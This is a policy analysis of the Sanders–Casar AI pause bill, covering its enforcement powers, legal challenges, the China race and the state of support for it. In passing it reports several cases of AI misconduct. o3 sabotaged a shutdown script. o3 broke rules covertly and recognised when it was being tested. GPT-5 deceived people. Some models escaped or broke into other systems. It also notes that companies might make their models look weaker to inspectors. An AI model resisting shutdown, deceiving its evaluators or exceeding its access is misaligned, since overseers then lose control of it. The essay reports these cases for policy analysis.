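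Licensing might favor large AI companies even if they don't influence the department. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, opposes the licensing and certification scheme in a bill by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, arguing that established developers "may fare fine" while startups "would fare even worse". A company of twenty people can't afford the hundred compliance lawyers that Alder can. There is some evidence for this from privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors just after Europe's data protection rules took effect in 2018, and that the vendor market became about 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share. Critics raised the same suspicion in May 2023, when Sam Altman suggested to a Senate committee that the government license the most capable models.

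The reply to concerns about small companies is that the compute threshold already exempts most of them. A startup that builds a product on someone else's model, or trains its own with 10^24 operations, would not need a charter unless the rules went beyond the reported definition. Companies that cross the threshold have usually raised a lot of money. Small firms have also survived drug regulation, and they originate more than half of new American drugs. But they often sell those drugs to large companies before the expensive final trials, so the market stays concentrated.

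Casar, who rejects voluntary commitments, would add that without a regulator, even one that companies might capture, those companies would regulate themselves. This is a good answer to someone who wants no regulator at all, but Congress would still need to guard against capture when designing the department. The department could publish its test results and its reasons for each approval. Congress could bar senior officials for several years from joining any company they had reviewed, though that would make hiring even harder. It could also pay for independent testers, since private verifiers that developers choose and pay depend on those developers for their next contract.

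## How the department would enforce the pause and the ban

Charters and approvals work on companies that apply for them. If a company trained a model in secret, or kept one it had no right to keep, the department would need to find out, deal with the model and get the people responsible punished. In their first summary, Sanders and Casar list four measures: supervised removal of dangerous capabilities, supervised destruction of superintelligence, forced dissolution of companies, and prison. They don't say who would carry out each one, so the last column here follows ordinary American practice:

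| Power | What triggers it | State of mind required | Who would probably act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | No violation needed, since the agency monitors frontier systems throughout their lives | None | The department, with a court's help if a company refuses |
| Removal of a capability | An ability such as subverting shutdown commands or hacking | None reported | The company, under the department's supervision |
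| Destruction | The system is superintelligent | None reported | The department, or a court if the owner objects |
| Dissolution | A company violates or tries to get around the pause or the bans | Unclear, perhaps recklessness | A federal court, at the Justice Department's request |
| Prison | A person does the same | Recklessness or worse | The Justice Department prosecutes and a jury decides |

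### Finding a violation

The sponsors' first summary does not mention subpoenas or inspections. The department would need both for monitoring, and the statute would have to authorize them, as Sanders's data center bill does for the energy secretary. Demands for documents would be relatively easy to enforce. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts have generally enforced an agency's demand if it is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant. A company also cannot refuse on the ground that its records would incriminate it, because only individuals have that right.

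Surprise visits are harder because the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner turns them away, though they can get one without evidence of a crime. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it counted only four, including gun dealing and mining. The department could make consent to inspections a condition of every charter, but that would not cover companies without a charter, the ones inspectors would most want to visit.

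Inspectors would also have to find the training runs. A run at the 10^25-operation threshold on 10,000 H100 chips takes 29 days and draws roughly 14 megawatts, including cooling. A company with 100,000 chips could do this with a tenth of its hardware while the rest served customers, and its electricity bill would look normal. Inspectors would therefore need the data center's own logs of which chips worked together and for how long.

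Employees may be a better source, since dozens of people usually know about a large run. But anyone who had worked on an illegal run would risk prison by reporting it. The Justice Department handles the same problem in price-fixing cases by not prosecuting the first cartel member to confess, and Congress could offer AI researchers a similar deal.

### Recklessness and the 20-year sentence

The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. In American criminal law, people are reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway. Suppose a company called Alder plans a run of 9.5 × 10^24 operations during the pause. Its engineers warn a manager that recalculating discarded results could add 10%, the manager ignores them, and the run ends at 1.045 × 10^25. A jury could find the manager reckless. If nobody at Alder had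 noticed the problem, the company would have been careless, but probably not reckless.

Recklessness would be much easier to prove under the precursor ban. A prosecutor could ask an executive whether they had read the sponsors' press release about what today's models can do. The company's own safety reports would be even better evidence. OpenAI's published deception rate for GPT-5, for example, would show that the company knew the model sometimes deceived people. A developer might therefore test less or stop publishing results. Courts treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, but only if they already believed it was probably true. Congress could better encourage testing and disclosure by shielding companies that promptly report what their tests find.

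The ban on funding a forbidden system raises the same issue for investors. A venture capitalist who pays for one particular model is an obvious target for enforcement, but a pension fund that owns shares in Google's parent company also helps pay for AI development, and its managers probably know that from the news.

Sanders and Casar's first summary also covers anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause or the ban. Federal courts usually require proof that a person charged with an attempt meant to commit the crime and took a substantial step towards it. A developer who split one large run into several small ones to stay under the threshold would fit that description well, but one who misread the counting rule would not.

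Cappelletti reports that violators could get up to 20 years in prison "in some cases", which suggests that the September 23 text sets lighter penalties for some offenses.

The Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and courts almost never force prosecutors to bring a case. A president who disliked the law could have the attorney general ignore violations. Executives who broke the law would still risk prosecution under the next administration unless they were pardoned, because the usual deadline for federal charges is five years.

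### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The sponsors call 20 years "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". Two federal statutes, 18 U.S.C. 832 and 42 U.S.C. 2272, contain most of those penalties:

| Law | Conduct | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 832(a) | Helping a terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism with a program for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction | Willful participation or knowing support | Up to 20 years |
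| 18 U.S.C. 832(c) | Developing or possessing a radiological weapon without authority | Not specified | Any number of years, or life |
| 42 U.S.C. 2272(b) | Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowing | 25 years to life |
| 42 U.S.C. 2272(a) | Handling nuclear material or running a reactor without the required license | Willful | Up to 10 years, or up to life if the offender meant to harm the US or help a foreign nation |
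| Sanders–Casar bill | Violating the pause or the bans | Reckless or worse | Up to 20 years |

The 20-year figure matches section 832(a), but that provision covers helping terrorists and hostile governments. Someone who builds an atomic bomb in the United States faces at least 25 years, so the bill would treat building a superintelligence more leniently. This is a little odd, given that the sponsors regard superintelligence as a threat to all of humanity.

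Violating the pause by training a model of 2 × 10^25 operations without permission is closer to running an unlicensed reactor, for which the ordinary maximum sentence is 10 years. The bill would allow twice that, and prosecutors would not have to prove that the violation was willful. The sponsors' comparison is a fair rough indication of seriousness, but it leaves out how much easier a conviction would be under their bill.

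### The corporate death penalty

The corporate death penalty would dissolve a company and cancel its charter, according to MeriTalk. The charter is the state document that creates a corporation and is separate from the department's permission to build AI. In early September, Stoll reported in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* that Sanders's office had not explained how the punishment would work or whether the company's assets would be liquidated.

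Most large American companies get their charters from Delaware, which can already revoke one for serious abuse. A closer model is RICO, the 1970 federal racketeering law, which lets the attorney general ask a federal judge to dissolve an enterprise, "making due provision for the rights of innocent persons". A dissolved company normally sells what it owns, pays its creditors and gives any remaining money to its shareholders. An AI company's most valuable assets might be its models, and selling them would give another company the same technology, so the AI statute would need to exclude models from the sale.

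Dissolution also affects companies unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly make AI, but Google also runs a search engine, an email service and the software on most of the world's phones. Under a rule the Supreme Court adopted in 1909, a corporation is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job for its benefit. In theory, one reckless manager in Google's AI division could cause the whole company to be dissolved. But Google could reduce that risk by moving its AI work into a subsidiary, since courts seldom hold a parent company responsible for a subsidiary's acts on the basis of ownership alone. Prosecutors could then dissolve the subsidiary while the parent kept its money and chips.

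Governments have usually avoided closing big companies. Since 1992, federal regulators have been able to revoke a national bank's charter over a money-laundering conviction. TD Bank pleaded guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy in 2024 and paid about $3 billion in penalties, but it kept its charter. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen helps explain the caution. After a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, the firm gave up auditing public companies, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing remained of the firm.

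A punishment this extreme could easily go unused. The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would hurt the company without destroying it. If the Sanders–Casar bill has no comparable fine, prosecutors who catch a company slightly over the threshold would have to choose between ruining it and charging only its staff.

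### Removing a dangerous capability

Punishment leaves the model itself in place. Researchers call the removal of knowledge or a skill from a trained model unlearning. A simple version trains the model to do badly on dangerous text while still doing well on everything else. The developer adjusts the parameters to minimize

L = L_keep − λ × L_forget

Here L_keep is the model's error on harmless text, L_forget is its error on dangerous text, and λ sets how strongly the developer pushes for forgetting. Because of the minus sign, training rewards mistakes on the dangerous text.

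A model can learn to give bad answers without losing the knowledge behind them. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and asked it about the rest. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy. Since the retraining had not included the remaining facts, most of that knowledge must still have been in the parameters.

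Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues later reported in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) that they could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the model's parameters. This takes very little computation compared with training a model.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text relevant to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering did no apparent harm to the models' other abilities, and they withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search engine might be less safe than it looks.

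Filtering requires retraining the model from scratch. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Bruce Lee and colleagues, describes a method that uses less compute. It applies ordinary unlearning, then trains a partly scrambled copy of the model to imitate the result. This came close to the durability of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute of a full retraining. Fully retraining the 405-billion-parameter model would take 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so this method would take 2.2 to 2.9 × 10^25. The pause would therefore forbid the training runs that both of these more durable methods require, unless Congress exempted removals ordered by the department.

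Most of these experiments concerned factual knowledge, usually of biology, in models much smaller than the best ones, whereas deception is a habit. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that special training had cut the o3 model's rate of covert rule-breaking from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. They also found that the model had become more likely to recognize when it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

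Removal would still be useful for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Customers cannot fine-tune it without the developer's help, so even shallow unlearning makes misuse harder for them. Shallow unlearning offers little protection against a thief or a dishonest employee, and almost none once the weights are public.

### Destroying a model

Deleting a model is technically simple, but it is hard to verify that no copies remain. At two bytes per parameter, the 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be copied in about 11 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Inspectors could watch Alder wipe every server it had declared and still not know whether an engineer had taken a copy home.

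The Federal Trade Commission has some experience with ordering the deletion of AI models. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition models built with users' pictures and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. A sworn statement works reasonably well when a company has little to gain from cheating, but it would be weaker protection for a system that was worth billions of dollars or that a foreign government wanted to steal.

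A system that met the bill's definition of superintelligence might also resist deletion. In 2025, the research group Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 to allow itself to be shut down, but the model sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 trials. The test was contrived, and o3 could not have stopped anyone from unplugging it. But a model that could copy itself to outside computers, as some of the summer's escaped models might have done, would have to be contained before anyone told it about the deletion.

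Destroying the system could also ruin the prosecution. To convict Alder's managers of building a superintelligence, the government would have to prove what the system could do, and the defense lawyers would want to run their own tests. The Supreme Court held in *California v. Trombetta* (1984) that the government must preserve evidence if it is clearly likely to help the defense and the defense cannot replace it. The department might therefore have to keep a dangerous system on a sealed, disconnected computer for years, until the trial and appeals ended. Congress could let the department delete the system sooner if a judge first allowed both sides to test it.

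Alder would keep its training code, its data and its staff. With 100,000 H100 chips, it could rebuild the model in 11 days.

### Training outside the country

A company could also rebuild its system abroad. American courts assume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Congress did so in both nuclear statutes. Section 832 provides for jurisdiction abroad, and the atomic weapons ban applies "inside or outside of the United States". The AI bill would need similar language to reach an American company's foreign subsidiary. Without it, prosecutors could probably still charge an engineer in Texas who directed a run on rented chips in Malaysia, since much of the conduct would have taken place in Texas.

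Catching people who had left the United States would be difficult however the bill was worded. Countries usually extradite people only for acts that are also crimes under their own law, and a country that wanted to attract AI companies would be unlikely to make training AI a crime.

### Likely challenges in court

Companies could challenge the pause before anyone was arrested, because federal courts let people contest a criminal law in advance if they face a credible threat of prosecution. The first lawsuits could arrive on the day the pause began. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted judges to orders that protect the parties who sue, so a developer that won early could train while its competitors remained paused.

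Schlangen, writing in Reason, criticized the bill for not defining recursive self-improvement and for using a recklessness standard. Any prediction of how courts would treat the bill, including these features, relies on analogy with cases about very different laws.

Vagueness is probably the companies' best argument against the precursor ban. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had been imagining a typical version of each crime and guessing how dangerous it was. A jury deciding whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence would have to imagine a machine that nobody has built. The government could reply that the bill lists six traits and that a jury would examine a real system. The Court said in *Johnson* that it did not doubt the validity of laws that apply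 a standard of substantial risk to actual conduct. Judges can also save a vague law by reading it narrowly, as they did in *Skilling v. United States* (2010), which limited a fraud statute to bribes and kickbacks. A narrow reading might save the traits about hacking and weapons but leave "greatly accelerate" open to challenge. The pause is much less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge because it uses a numerical threshold, 10^25, provided the statute explains how to count toward it.

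Companies would also invoke free speech. Federal appeals courts have held that computer code can be speech, including in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a professor who wanted to publish encryption programs online. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. The government would make the same argument about training runs. The argument has some force, because nobody writes a model's parameters or can read them as an argument, and a limit on computing operations applies whatever the model talks about. Even if a court found that the law burdened speech, it might uphold the law on national security grounds, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) with a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it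 banned. The government would have more difficulty defending a ban on publishing or possessing open weights, which researchers use to study and criticize AI. The deception trait would also be harder to defend, since it depends on the content of what a system tells people.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this to raisins that growers had to hand over under a federal program, and companies would argue that it also applies to models. The best precedent for the government is *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down cedar trees that carried a disease fatal to nearby apple orchards, and the Court did not require the state to pay for the trees. Destroying a dangerous model is more like felling a diseased tree than collecting raisins to sell.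 That argument works for a superintelligence, but less well for a chatbot that millions of people had used legally for a year before the precursor ban made it contraband. Even if the government lost, it could probably still destroy the chatbot, since the usual remedy is to compensate the owner.

Companies could bring a separate claim for business lost during the pause. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking and that judges should weigh the circumstances. It added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". A 12-month pause would therefore be fairly safe, but a six-year pause could become expensive for the government.

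Finally, companies could argue that Congress had delegated its lawmaking power to the department. Courts ask only whether Congress has given an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a law for lacking one since the 1930s. It rejected such a challenge 6–3 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned fees that pay for rural phone and internet service. An instruction to ensure "safe and secure" AI, the phrase in the sponsors' first summary, resembles the instruction to protect public health that the Court upheld for air pollution rules in 2001. The companies' better argument is that people could go to prison for breaking the department's rules. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court let the attorney general temporarily add drugs to the list of banned substances, but left open whether Congress must give more specific guidance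 when an agency's decision creates a crime. The sponsors could largely avoid the issue by writing the main offenses into the statute and punishing breaches of the department's rules with fines.

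## What an American pause would do while other countries continue

Even a perfectly enforced pause would stop only the developers that American law can reach. Companies in Beijing or Paris could keep training larger models. The bill's provisions on other countries cover only superintelligence, and the pause would start whether or not any other government agreed to anything.

### The international provisions

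According to Sanders and Casar's first summary, the bill would make it US policy to pursue "international agreements, allied coordination, and policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The September 23 version would require the Department of Artificial Intelligence to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligent AI, Roll Call reports.

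Congress can write that instruction but can't do much to enforce it. The Supreme Court wrote in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936) that the president alone negotiates with other countries and that "Congress itself is powerless to invade" that field. A reluctant president could send a few officials to a meeting and claim to be pursuing an agreement. If negotiators produced a treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it.

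Export controls depend on help from allies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. The Commerce Department runs the American controls, so the new department would have to persuade Commerce as well as foreign governments.

The agreements would also cover much less than the pause. They would ban superintelligence, while the pause covers any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. If China signed and obeyed such a ban, Chinese companies could still train models that would be illegal to train in California. A treaty would not end the pause either. As Stan describes it, the pause depends on the department's staff and rules.

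### The objection that China would take the lead

According to Cappelletti, one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions is that China could carry on while the United States slows down. Trump made a version of this argument at the United Nations the day before Sanders and Casar published the bill. He said that the country was "leading now over China by a lot" and would keep it that way. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, but he had just announced that he would use "superintelligence" for all AI, because "artificial" makes it sound fake. His remark is therefore an argument against slowing any kind of AI, and only weak evidence that he wants machines that outperform people at everything.

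Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose funders include technology companies, said in a September 3 statement that the bill would give China a strategic advantage, because China would not stop when the United States did (ITIF, 2026). He said a decisive Chinese lead would damage the American economy and national security while "doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks".

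Trump's claim partly undercuts Castro's. If the American lead is large, the country can afford a short pause.

### How long the lead would last

The research organization Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If Chinese developers kept up their pace while the best American models stood still, the lead would be gone after seven months. China would be five months ahead after a 12-month pause and more than five years ahead after a six-year pause.

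This probably overstates the loss from a short pause. It is easier to follow than to lead, and Chinese companies have been able to learn from American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for training. If American companies stopped releasing better models, their rivals would have to find more of the next improvements themselves.

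The estimate is more realistic for a long pause. American researchers could keep improving their methods on models below the threshold, but a Chinese company could apply similar methods to a run of 10^26 operations. At the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated, a tenfold advantage in compute equals about 27 months of efficiency progress.

A shortage of advanced chips is China's main weakness in AI. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers that Epoch had catalogued by early 2025, and China had about 15%. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, not money. But during the pause, American companies would be unable to use their larger share for the biggest training runs, where it helps them most.

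Export controls can make very large training runs difficult in China, but they are unlikely to prevent runs at the bill's threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about eight weeks on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At the same rate, those chips could complete 10^25 operations in just under six months. To stop such a run, controls would have to keep a few thousand chips out of a country that already has far more, and the controls have not been getting stricter. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more advanced H200 to approved Chinese customers. Smuggling weakens the controls further, and the Justice Department has charged several people with illegally sending Nvidia chips to China.

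Chinese progress would still reach the United States through open-weight models. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and Moonshot did the same that July with Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

An American company barred from training a successor to its own model could still download a successor to Kimi, and so could a criminal. The precursor ban might make it illegal to possess such a file in the United States if the model had a listed trait such as hacking, but Moonshot would be free to keep publishing. Castro is right that an American pause would leave this risk in place. The pause would still reduce the risk from the most capable systems while only American companies could build them, a period of months by Epoch's figures.

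### What a delay would cost

Castro's other objection is that Americans would lose the benefits of more capable AI, which could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. ITIF calls these benefits "already tangible" and considers the dire risks mostly speculative.

Castro's statement came out on the day the sponsors announced the bill, almost three weeks before they published the text, and it describes the whole proposal as a ban on future advances. That description is too broad for the pause, which is temporary and would let companies build specialized biology models below the threshold. It is more accurate now than it was then, because the bill's ban on precursor characteristics is permanent and may cover general-purpose models that people already use.

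The claim that some risks are speculative has held up less well, since by September OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported models that broke into other organizations' systems.

However, a pause could lead to deaths by delaying medical treatments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year worldwide. If a 12-month pause caused a one-year delay in treatments that would prevent a tenth of those deaths, about a million people would die as a result.

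Whether the pause is worth the million deaths from delaying AI's benefits depends on how much it reduces the danger. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). With 8 billion people alive, lowering that chance from 10% to 9.9% would save 8 million lives on average, far more than the delay would take. But if a Chinese company built the same system a few months later, the pause might not lower the chance at all, and the million deaths would remain. The lost-benefits objection therefore depends largely on the China objection.

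Castro's alternative is to do safety research and testing while capabilities keep growing. Amodei, who runs a company that has tried this for years, now thinks it is not enough. The essay argues for slowing capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

### The sponsors' replies and the case for prohibition

Casar answers the companies better than he answers Castro. He argues that no other industry sets safety rules by its own tolerance for risk, which is a good reason to regulate American developers. The argument applies equally to Chinese developers, but Congress cannot set their tolerance for risk.

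Stan quotes Sanders comparing the situation to driving towards a cliff, where "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal". There is no point in winning the race if it means going over the edge. The comparison works for a country whose own AI would escape its control. But a superintelligence built in China could kill Americans too, so an American pause alone would not protect them.

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that other countries have their own reasons to slow down, because no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. On the day the bill came out, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot". A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, recommends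 that Britain ban the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere, because a technology that nobody can control would deprive every state of its sovereignty.

This argument supports acting before others do, because a country loses nothing by being the first to give up something it would be mad to build. But it would persuade only governments that believe superintelligence is uncontrollable. A government that expected to control it would see it as a decisive weapon. The argument also supports the permanent ban much better than the pause. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations can write software, analyze intelligence and find flaws in an enemy's computers without threatening humanity, so other countries have strong reasons to build it.

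Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI would require a deal with China. He urged Trump to agree on limits with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence. Cappelletti expected AI safety to be central to the two leaders' talks that week. Sanders told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan had been "smart enough to understand that he had to sit down with Gorbachev". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a more modest agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

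The Reagan comparison supports a treaty but not a one-sided pause. Reagan began putting new missiles in Europe in 1983 and kept them there until both sides agreed, in a 1987 treaty, to destroy theirs under inspection. John F. Kennedy is a better precedent for the bill. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and within two months the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning them. Richard Nixon also acted first, giving up biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing a ban in 1972, because the treaty had no inspections.

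Foreign monitors could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away. But a training run looks like any other work in a data center, so an AI treaty would need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows how intrusive that could be. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold, and monitor clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. At 40% of their full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so leaving clusters of that size unmonitored would carry little risk. The Chinese and American governments would each have to let outsiders watch the computers they use for their most sensitive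 work. The two countries' biggest agreement on AI by the end of 2024 was a joint statement, which required no inspections, by Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The slowdowns that AI companies propose

Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI paused training after its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Altman said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" while society adapted. But experts told Fortune (2026) that no company could credibly slow down alone. Anthropic had given much the same reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Employees who signed a July letter wanted the government to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. American antitrust law is another reason to involve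 the government, since competitors who privately agree to hold back their products may be breaking it.

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said in June that a credible slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to check on the others.

On September 12, Amodei went further and called on the industry to slow down. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*, quotes the appeal that "we owe it to humanity to try". Amodei wants capabilities to grow more slowly but not stop, and expects progress "will still seem fast". Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, a personal newsletter on the industry, writes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that evening. Parekh describes the plan as companies slowing themselves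 and asking the government to make everyone comply, and adds that neither Washington nor Beijing took it up. Two days before Amodei's appeal, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that many of these companies use, had opposed slowing down.

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the largest training runs would stop on the first day. A slowdown of the kind Amodei wants would presumably let them continue as long as capabilities grew more slowly, so someone would have to measure that growth. A cap on training compute would not be enough, because better methods would keep making models more capable with the same compute. Inspectors would have to test the models directly, and a company that wanted to go faster would have a reason to make its models look weaker than they were.

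| Proposal | Who would bind whom | What would trigger limits | Must other countries join first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar pause | Congress binds everyone within reach of US law | Training compute of 10^25 operations | No |
| Anthropic's position in June | Leading laboratories in several countries bind one another | Conditions they all accept | Yes, and each must be able to verify the others |
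| Amodei's plan in September | Companies slow themselves, then the government binds them all | Capabilities growing faster than risk prevention | The other American company heads agreed without China |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | Governments bind themselves and their companies | Training compute above 10^24 operations | Yes, starting with the United States and China |

The United States would lose its lead more slowly under the company proposals than under the bill, because American laboratories would keep developing AI. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google halved their pace and Chinese companies kept theirs, a seven-month lead would last 14 months, compared with seven under a full pause. Negotiators would have twice as long to reach a deal with China before the lead disappeared, but the proposals would provide less safety than the bill because the world's most capable models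 would keep improving during the talks.

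## Support, rival proposals and the bill's prospects in Congress

AI companies could start slowing down without a vote, but the bill's pause needs majorities in both chambers of Congress and probably a president's signature. Sanders and Casar have some supporters inside the companies. However, many groups and lawmakers who want tougher AI rules have backed milder proposals.

### Who has endorsed the bill

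The sponsors' September 3 release named no outside supporters. Cappelletti reported that by September 23, AI experts and current employees of AI companies had signed on as supporters. One was Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Another was Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer. Scholz thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

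Both men support the bill, but the remarks Cappelletti quotes are about superintelligence. Scholz calls a ban on developing it "a positive change for the foreseeable future". In them, neither man defends a pause at 10^25 operations or a new department, the parts of the bill most likely to affect their employers soon.

Far more people have signed statements in favor of other measures. "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement by AI company employees, has more than 1,300 signatories, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. It calls for an international effort, so someone could sign it and still oppose a pause that binds only Americans.

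The "Statement on Superintelligence" from October 2025, which Sanders cites in his data center bill, is closer to the permanent ban. Its signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. But the prohibition they called for could end one day, and they signed eleven months before the text of the Sanders–Casar bill existed, so signing the statement was not an endorsement of that bill.

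The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors without backing the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

A letter to Senate leaders that the Alliance had signed a week earlier shows what that approach might be. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026), and the other signatories include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding federal safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They described these as the least they would accept and did not ask for a pause or a new department. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the superintelligence statement,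 also signed. Groups that fear catastrophe from AI can therefore agree on a regulator much more easily than on pausing AI development until one exists.

### What the public thinks

Polling also shows more support for a federal agency to regulate AI than for a pause. In 2023, Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults about both ideas. They estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose it. When they asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, about 70% said yes and 21% said no.

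In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Most respondents would accept slower development for the sake of safety, but that doesn't mean they want development to stop.

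The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults about superhuman AI that autumn. It reported that 64% thought developers should never build such AI, or should not build it until it was proved safe and controllable. The figure combines both answers, and only people who answered "never" clearly agree with the bill's permanent ban. The institute also campaigns for a prohibition, which is a reason to check the survey's wording closely.

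With samples this large, random error is only about two percentage points, and the choice of question affects the results much more. None of these questions mentioned prison, the forced closure of companies or the risk of falling behind China, all of which opponents would bring up.

The surveys also predate the escapes of summer 2026, which may have increased support for a pause. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (December 2026) reported that a poll for their newsletter, Transformer, found that voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. A slowdown could mean Amodei's plan as easily as Sanders's. The poll that Cappelletti cites found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, which is more relevant to the data center moratorium than to the pause.

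### The rival bills

By early December, three other proposals for regulating frontier AI were attracting serious attention: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

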